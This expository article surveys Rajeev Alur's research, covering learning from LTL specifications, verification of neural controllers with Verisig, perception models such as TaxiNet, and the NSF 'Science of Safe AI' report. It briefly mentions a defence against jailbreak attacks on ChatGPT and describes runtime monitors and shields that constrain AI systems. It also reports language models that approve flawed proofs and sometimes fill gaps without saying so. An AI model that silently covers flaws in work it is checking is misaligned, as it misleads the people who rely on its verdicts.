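Alur and colleagues proved a similar result at the same time, using a safety specification and two environments that each have a different safe action. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger. Alur and colleagues showed that some specifications have no PAC algorithm, whereas Yang and colleagues showed that an LTL formula has one exactly when it is finitary, meaning that its truth depends only on a fixed number of initial steps. Yang and colleagues also ran 15 existing combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed far more samples as p fell.

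Both proofs rely on a lack of robustness that Michael Littman and colleagues had pointed out in 2017. A tiny error in an estimated probability has little effect on a discounted reward, but it can turn the best policy for an LTL formula into one that always fails. Average rewards are also sensitive to such errors, so translating LTL into them gives convergence but no PAC guarantee.

These are worst-case results over all possible environments. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms often do well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. The theorems still matter for a safety case, because good results on a test track cannot rule out a rare transition the agent has never seen.

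### What has to be known or given up

The simplest remedy is to use a finite horizon. When the formula depends only on the first H steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 after step H if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected reward then equals the probability of success, and the PAC guarantees for finite-horizon rewards carry over. Yang and colleagues place SPECTRL in this category. However, the guarantees apply to algorithms for finitely many states, and SPECTRL replaces the all-or-nothing reward with one that is easier to learn from.

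A finite horizon also changes the task. In the tutorial's example with e = 0.001, a₂ reaches s₁ within 100 steps only about 9% of the time, so a₁ becomes the right choice. With 1,000 steps, a₂ succeeds about 63% of the time and is the right choice again. It changes patrol tasks more, because over a finite run "Always Eventually b" means only that b is true at the last step.

Another option is to keep the endless run but assume something about the environment. If the learner knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, it can try an action 459 times in state g and be 99% sure of seeing where it leads. If it knew which transitions were possible, even without their probabilities, it could tell the two environments apart at once. The tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues lists PAC algorithms for both assumptions, and others that need the environment's mixing time (roughly,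 how long it takes to settle into its long-run behaviour) or bounds on the length of runs. An engineer may be able to justify such a bound for a board game or a simulator with known noise, but this is harder for a street.

A discount factor can also work if it is close enough to 1. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors, one for states where the automaton accepts and a larger one elsewhere, and shows that when both are close enough to 1, the best policy for the reward is also the best for the formula. How close they must be depends on the transition probabilities. In the a₁/a₂ example, γ has to exceed 1/(1 + e), which is about 0.999 for e = 0.001, and the user cannot compute this bound without knowing e. In practice, people choose a large value and hope it is large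 enough.

### Discounted LTL

The remaining option is to change what the formula means. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a logic with the same syntax as LTL that gives each run a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman proposed this logic for model checking in 2014, and the 2023 paper adapts it to learning. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. If p is first true at step n, "eventually p" has the value λⁿ. If p is first false at step n, "always p" has the value 1 − λⁿ. "Not" subtracts a value from 1, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.

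For λ = 0.99, the warehouse robot's two requirements come out as follows:

| Run | Ordinary LTL | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target at step 10 | satisfies "eventually g" | 0.90 |
| Reaches the target at step 1,000 | satisfies "eventually g" | 0.00004 |
| First hits an obstacle at step 10 | violates "always ¬o" | 0.10 |
| First hits an obstacle at step 1,000 | violates "always ¬o" | 0.99996 |

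Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for every discounted LTL formula, because discounting makes late events count for little. The algorithm picks a step T after which nothing can change the value by more than the tolerance (299 steps for λ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05), and then solves the finite-horizon problem up to T. It is impractical because it treats every history of true and false propositions as a separate state, and a single proposition can have up to 2²⁹⁹ histories over 299 steps.

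If all operators in a formula share the same λ, Alur and colleagues can construct a finite reward machine whose discounted total equals the value of the formula on every run, so any algorithm for discounted rewards can be used. They build the machine from the parts of the formula. For "p is true now", the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step if p holds at the start, for a discounted total of 1, and otherwise gives no reward. For "not", it replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c. For "or", it runs the machines for both halves side by side, tracks the difference between their totals, and drops one as soon as its total can no longer catch up.

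When a formula uses different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In the paper's example, the agent waits for a random time, then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving on for good. One part of the formula rewards a long stay that starts early, and the other rewards moving on soon. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is about 127 steps after a wait of 10, and about 475 after a wait of 50. Since the wait can be any length, no policy with finite memory is optimal in every case, although one can come as close as the user likes. It was still an open question whether an algorithm can compute the best policy from known transition probabilities in this general case.

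With discounting, the formula no longer describes the original task. On "eventually reach s₁" with λ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, a₁ has a value of 0.495 and a₂ about 0.089. These are the earlier discounted rewards divided by 100, so a₁, which was the wrong answer, is now the right one by definition. That may be what the user wants if a delivery 1,000 steps late is worthless. Discounting is harder to accept for safety, because a robot that crashes at step 1,000 scores almost as well as one that never crashes. It can also give a good score to a contradiction. No run satisfies "always p and eventually not p" in ordinary LTL, but a run that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false has a discounted value of about 0.5.

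### Several agents with their own specifications

When several agents each have their own task, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. A common aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Some equilibria are much worse than others. For example, if two cars wait at a crossing and neither can get through unless the other makes room, both staying put forever can be an equilibrium.

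*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that searches for equilibria in which the agents do well as a group. Jothimurugan's thesis illustrates the method with a black car and a blue car at an intersection. Each car's specification gives an abstract graph, as in DiRL, and a product of the two graphs represents the cars' joint progress. The algorithm considers candidate joint policies in an order that favours high social welfare and checks whether each can be an equilibrium.

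For the check, it adds punishment strategies, which the other agents adopt if one of them departs from the plan. Suppose the plan lets the black car go first, and the black car succeeds with probability 0.95 and the blue car with probability 0.90 (the numbers are invented). The blue car might do better by cutting in. If the black car responds by blocking the way, and this limits the blue car's probability of success to at most 0.92, the blue car gains no more than 0.02 by cutting in. The check therefore depends on what the other agents can enforce against one that deviates, much as in alternating-time temporal logic, but with probabilities.

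The result is, with high probability, an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The impossibility results above do not rule out this guarantee for finite-horizon tasks. The evidence on social welfare is experimental. In tests by Jothimurugan and colleagues, their algorithm found equilibria with high welfare, while the existing methods they compared it with found either no equilibrium or one with lower welfare.

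## How can a learned controller be checked, and what does Alur say safe autonomy requires?

An agent with a high success rate in simulation may still always fail from some starting position. Once training ends, the policy stops changing, so a designer who has a model of the physical system can go back to formal verification and try to prove that the controller and the system, running together, never reach a bad state. This is difficult because the controller is usually a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums and nonlinear functions.

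By 2018, tools could prove facts about a network on its own, for example that inputs in a certain range never push the output above some limit. Such limits do not show whether a car steered by the network will crash, because an angle that is safe in the middle of a corridor may cause a crash near the wall. Most of these tools also relied on piecewise-linear equations, which cannot describe how a real car moves. *Verisig* (2018), which Alur wrote with Radoslav Ivanov, James Weimer, George Pappas and Insup Lee, instead translates the network into a hybrid automaton, the form engineers already used for the physical system.

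### A neural network as a hybrid automaton

Verisig handles neurons that apply the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), or the closely related tanh. The slope of the sigmoid depends only on its value: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). To compute σ(x) for a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then

g(0) = 1/2

g′(t) = x · g(t) · (1 − g(t))

g(1) = σ(x)

So a quantity that starts at 1/2 and follows this differential equation for one unit of time ends at the neuron's output. For x = 2, it starts at 0.5, rises at an initial rate of 0.5, and reaches 0.881, which is σ(2). The time t is used only for this calculation and is separate from the time in which the car moves.

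All the neurons in a layer follow their equations at once and form one mode of a hybrid automaton. At t = 1 the automaton switches to the mode for the next layer. The switch computes the new weighted sums from the values just reached, and resets every g to 1/2 and t to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N main variables. Verisig joins this automaton to the one for the physical system and passes the result to Flow*, an existing tool that encloses all the states reachable from a given set of starting states.

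The paper has a small example with two inputs, y₁ between 2 and 3 and y₂ between 1 and 2, and the output

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2)

All the weights are positive, so the smallest inputs give the smallest output and the largest inputs give the largest. The output u therefore lies between 5.69 and 6.49. A trained network has a mixture of positive and negative weights, so checking only the smallest and largest inputs is not enough to bound its output.

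Ivanov and colleagues prove that reachability is decidable for a network with one hidden layer, given ranges for the inputs and mild conditions on the weights. If Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true, reachability is also decidable for deeper networks. Neither result extends to the network and the physical system together.

They tried the tool on two controllers:

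| System | Hidden layers | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 layers of 16 neurons | reaches the hilltop with a reward of at least 90 | proved for 12 of 13 starting intervals, in 8 to 24 minutes each |
| Quadrotor | 2 layers of 20 neurons | stays within 0.32 m of its planned path | proved for all 16 starting squares, in 11 to 59 minutes each |

In Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, the engine is too weak for the hill, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Researchers usually count the task as solved when the average reward over 100 random starts is at least 90. Verisig's proof covers every start in an interval, a much stronger claim. The proof failed on the leftmost interval, and when the researchers tried the start at its far end, the car earned only 88. An average over random starts could easily have hidden this low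 score.

### Why errors grow over long tasks

For the next, harder test, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (*Case Study*, 2019) trained controllers for a small racing car that has to take a right-angled turn between two hallways. The car senses its surroundings only through LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays. They had to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds.

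A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays. With 21 rays, Verisig verified seven of twelve controllers. With 41, it nearly finished verifying one, but 2 of the 100 pieces of the problem were still running after 24 hours. With 61, it finished none. Analyzing the network took about 10% of the computing time. Most of the rest was spent analyzing the LiDAR, because a ray that might hit either of two walls splits the analysis into two cases, and the cases multiply.

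The other problem, known as the wrapping effect, is that the enclosures grow faster than the sets they contain. Suppose a tool encloses the car's possible states in a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the motion then turns that square by 45 degrees. A new upright square has to be √2 times as wide to contain it. After ten such steps, the enclosure would be 32 times as wide as the true set, and it would probably overlap a wall that the car never comes near.

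Verisig can start with smaller pieces, but then it has more of them to check. *Verisig 2.0*, a 2021 paper by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, aims to reduce the effect directly. Its tool describes each set by a polynomial plus an error interval. Before each layer, it rotates the coordinates to line up with the set so that a box fits more tightly. When the error interval gets too large, the tool replaces the set with a slightly larger one that has no separate error term, because errors grow more slowly when they are included in the polynomial. It also computes the neurons of a layer in parallel.

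Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of the 17 controllers in its tests, compared with 11 for the original. Verifying the racing car took 57 minutes on 40 processor cores, down from more than 14 hours. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded both versions under the same contract. Other groups have since made further progress. *POLAR-Express* (2023) reports faster verification and tighter enclosures than six other tools.

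Tighter enclosures delay the growth of errors but do not stop it, so a whole lap is still out of reach as a single proof. In work that forms a chapter of Jothimurugan's thesis, Jothimurugan and colleagues instead divide the track into five types of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Each type has an entry region and an exit region, and the proof has two parts:

- From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
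- The exit region of every segment lies inside the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

If both conditions hold, the car is safe on a track of any length built from these segments, because the error resets at each entry region. The proof uses DiRL's idea of splitting a task into subtasks. An algorithm proposes the regions from simulated runs, and Verisig then tries to prove the first condition.

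A separate network uses the car's LiDAR readings to predict which segment the car is in, then selects one of the learned controllers. Early in a sharp turn, it may well predict "straight" because the far corner is out of range. The proof therefore covers this network and the controllers together, including when the prediction is wrong.

Splitting the task also helped with learning. None of the single networks trained on a whole track completed a lap, while the combined controller drove all the tracks the researchers tried. But the proofs took a lot of computing time. The entry region was roughly 10 cm by 25 cm, and the researchers cut it into 1,000 small squares for each of the four turns. A square took between 6 and 12 hours on average, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. The total was about 36,500 hours of computing time, or 19 days on their 80-core machine with every core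 busy. This was for a simple setup with 21 LiDAR rays, constant throttle and no other cars on the track.

### A proof about a model

The most common objection to formal guarantees is that they cover the model and not the world. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in their 2019 case study by putting the twelve 21-ray controllers on the real car, with ten runs each. They did so first in a hallway where they had covered most of the reflective surfaces, and then in the same hallway as it normally was:

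| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, normal hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One of the verified controllers crashed in all ten runs in the normal hallway. When a LiDAR ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reads open space where there is a wall, and the LiDAR model did not include such rays. The researchers conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the model is accurate. Their covered-hallway results show that the model was fairly good there, but the controllers that Verisig could not verify drove as safely as the verified ones. A proof may fail only because the enclosure is too loose.

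The proofs gave some sign of which controllers would crash. Verisig had to cut the starting range into 0.2 cm pieces for the two verified controllers that crashed most often, while 0.5 cm pieces were enough for the other five, which each had nine safe runs out of ten in the normal hallway. A controller that needs finer pieces tends to react sharply to small changes in its input. The researchers could also reproduce the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, so the model could be fixed. But they could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays, so they had no controller to verify against the better model.

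### When the input is an image

A formula can calculate the length of each LiDAR ray from the car's position, but there is no such formula for a camera, and nobody can write down in logic which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* by measuring how often the perception network is wrong. Their main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from a picture of a taxiway how far the plane is from the centreline and which way it is pointing.

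For each true position of the plane, they count how often TaxiNet gives each possible answer on a set of test images. If it is right on 90 of 100 images and places the plane too far left on the other 10, their model gives those answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Combining this model with the controller and the plane's motion gives a Markov chain, and a standard tool can then compute the probability that the plane strays too far from the centreline. The network's size makes no difference because the method only uses the network's answers.

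The test images have to match the conditions, however. TaxiNet's estimate of heading was right 91% of the time in bright images and 54% in dark ones, so Watson and colleagues built a separate model for each. The table gives the worst-case probability of straying over two periods of 20 steps, for a plane that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

| Light in the two periods | Probability of straying |
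|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 |
| dark, dark | 0.551 |
| all images pooled | 0.307 |

A designer using the pooled model, as earlier work did, would have rejected the system in daylight and trusted it far too much at dusk.

If the order of conditions is unknown, the designer can look for a requirement on the plane's position that holds before and after every period. If each period fails with probability at most ε, a sequence of k periods fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Even a small error rate can therefore become serious on a long trip. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 10% after 10 periods and 63% after 100.

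This is a good answer to the objection that perception is hard to specify, but the guarantee is weaker than Verisig's. It holds only if an expert has listed the relevant conditions and collected representative images for each. The model also samples a new image at every step, whereas a patch of glare may mislead the real network many times in a row.

Alur has also worked on checking temporal properties of video and audio. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Penn and Toyota, starts with a detector that gives each frame of a video a score for an object such as "car". It uses these scores to compute a score for an LTL formula such as "a car is present until a pedestrian appears". It first smooths the detector's scores over short windows, since a car does not vanish for a single frame. It then treats the smoothed scores as probabilities of independent events,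 so the score for "always car" is the product of the scores in all frames.

A fixed cut-off of 0.5 does not work with products, because six frames at 0.9 give 0.53 and pass, but a seventh equally good frame lowers the result to 0.48. Khare and colleagues therefore lower the cut-off to what a detector with 0.5 in every frame would get, which is 0.008 for seven frames. This is lenient. Even without smoothing, six frames at 0.9 and one at 0.05 give 0.027 and pass, although the car is almost certainly missing from one frame. The leniency matters little for searching an archive, where LogSTOP beat large vision and audio models by at least 16% in matching clips to queries, but it would matter a great deal in a safety monitor. The researchers also acknowledge that the independence assumption rarely holds.

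### Alur's position and the ASSET center

As director of ASSET, Alur has an aim broader than guarantees for cars and medical devices, which he described to Penn Engineering in late 2023 as "making AI models explainable, safe, fair, ethical and unbiased". He thinks this requires machine learning, statistics and language processing as well as formal methods, and industry partners to bring real problems. He said that he and his colleagues had not expected the AI boom and, having seen the limits of current tools, were "working as quickly as we can to keep these tools safe".

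Penn founded ASSET (AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness) in the summer of 2022. By late 2023 it had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students, and had held a symposium on trustworthy AI for health care. Much of its work has little to do with theorem proving. For example, Eric Wong's group found that inserting small typos into a user's request cut the success rate of certain attacks on ChatGPT's safeguards from 80% to below 1%. Osbert Bastani, Alur's co-author on SPECTRL, was working on chatbots that report how likely their answers are to be right.

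In February 2025 ASSET hosted a workshop that Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers from the NSF's program on safe learning-enabled systems attended, along with others from machine learning and language processing. Their joint report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), draws on four working groups with their own discussion leads, so its claims are not Alur's alone.

The report's main demand is that engineers should make safety a primary goal, alongside accuracy, when they design learning algorithms, rather than leave it to a check at the end. What counts as safe depends on the setting. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory, but in the home of someone who needs care, the spill may cause a fall. Scale also matters, because a fleet of cars that all make the same mistake does more harm than one bad driver.

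The participants also claim that industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to profit from, and conclude that governments should fund academic research on it. The report gives no data for the claim about industry, and most of the participants are academics whose field would receive the money. The argument is plausible for work that takes years to become profitable, such as proof methods, but weaker for preventing failures that would lose a company customers or get it sued.

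### Worst-case guarantees, statistics and large models

*Science of Safe AI* compares worst-case guarantees, roughly the kind Verisig provides, with statistical guarantees, roughly the kind in the TaxiNet study. A worst-case guarantee covers every input that the assumptions allow, but it is hard to obtain for large systems. A statistical guarantee is more practical and handles uncertainty naturally, but it can miss rare events and may fail when conditions change. It is also hard to combine with proofs about the ordinary software around the model. The participants also warn that a system built around exaggerated worst cases may become so cautious that it is less safe. A car that brakes hard for every shadow would be an example.

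According to the report, formal verification has serious trouble with scale and often cannot handle "semantic properties", such as whether an image shows a pedestrian. The report adds that strong formal bounds are difficult to achieve in practice for large language models. In Alur's own work, by comparison, the largest network that Verisig 2.0 verified together with its physical system had two layers of 200 neurons.

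The participants respond by seeking the guarantee outside the network. A monitor can check a running system against a temporal formula, a "shield" can block actions that would violate it, and designers can place the model inside a larger program that limits the damage it can do. A shield doesn't depend on analyzing the network's internals, so it can work with a network of any size. But it still requires accurate information about the system's surroundings, and the report notes that monitors have no ground truth at run time. In the hallway, a monitor that relied on the same LiDAR would also have missed the wall.

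The report also cites "guaranteed safe AI", a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues to prove that AI systems meet a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. The racing car is a small trial of that idea, and its failure came from the world model rather than the proof. *Science of Safe AI* calls for the assumptions in such models to be explicit. This helps engineers see what to test, but they will not list reflections if they have never thought of them.

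Alur's work on mathematical proofs applies statistical testing to language models themselves. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on judging proofs of Olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. Two were frontier models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open models. Averaged over correct and flawed proofs, accuracy ranged from about 77% to 88%, so the small models were not far behind. But they were much less consistent, more often giving different verdicts when asked about the same proof three times.

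The models typically erred by accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty step and approved it, and sometimes it filled a gap with its own argument without mentioning the gap. One of the researchers' prompts makes use of the second habit by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Their final method makes twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of proofs, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times from 76.8% to 92.0%. Consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct, because a model can approve the same flawed proof every time.
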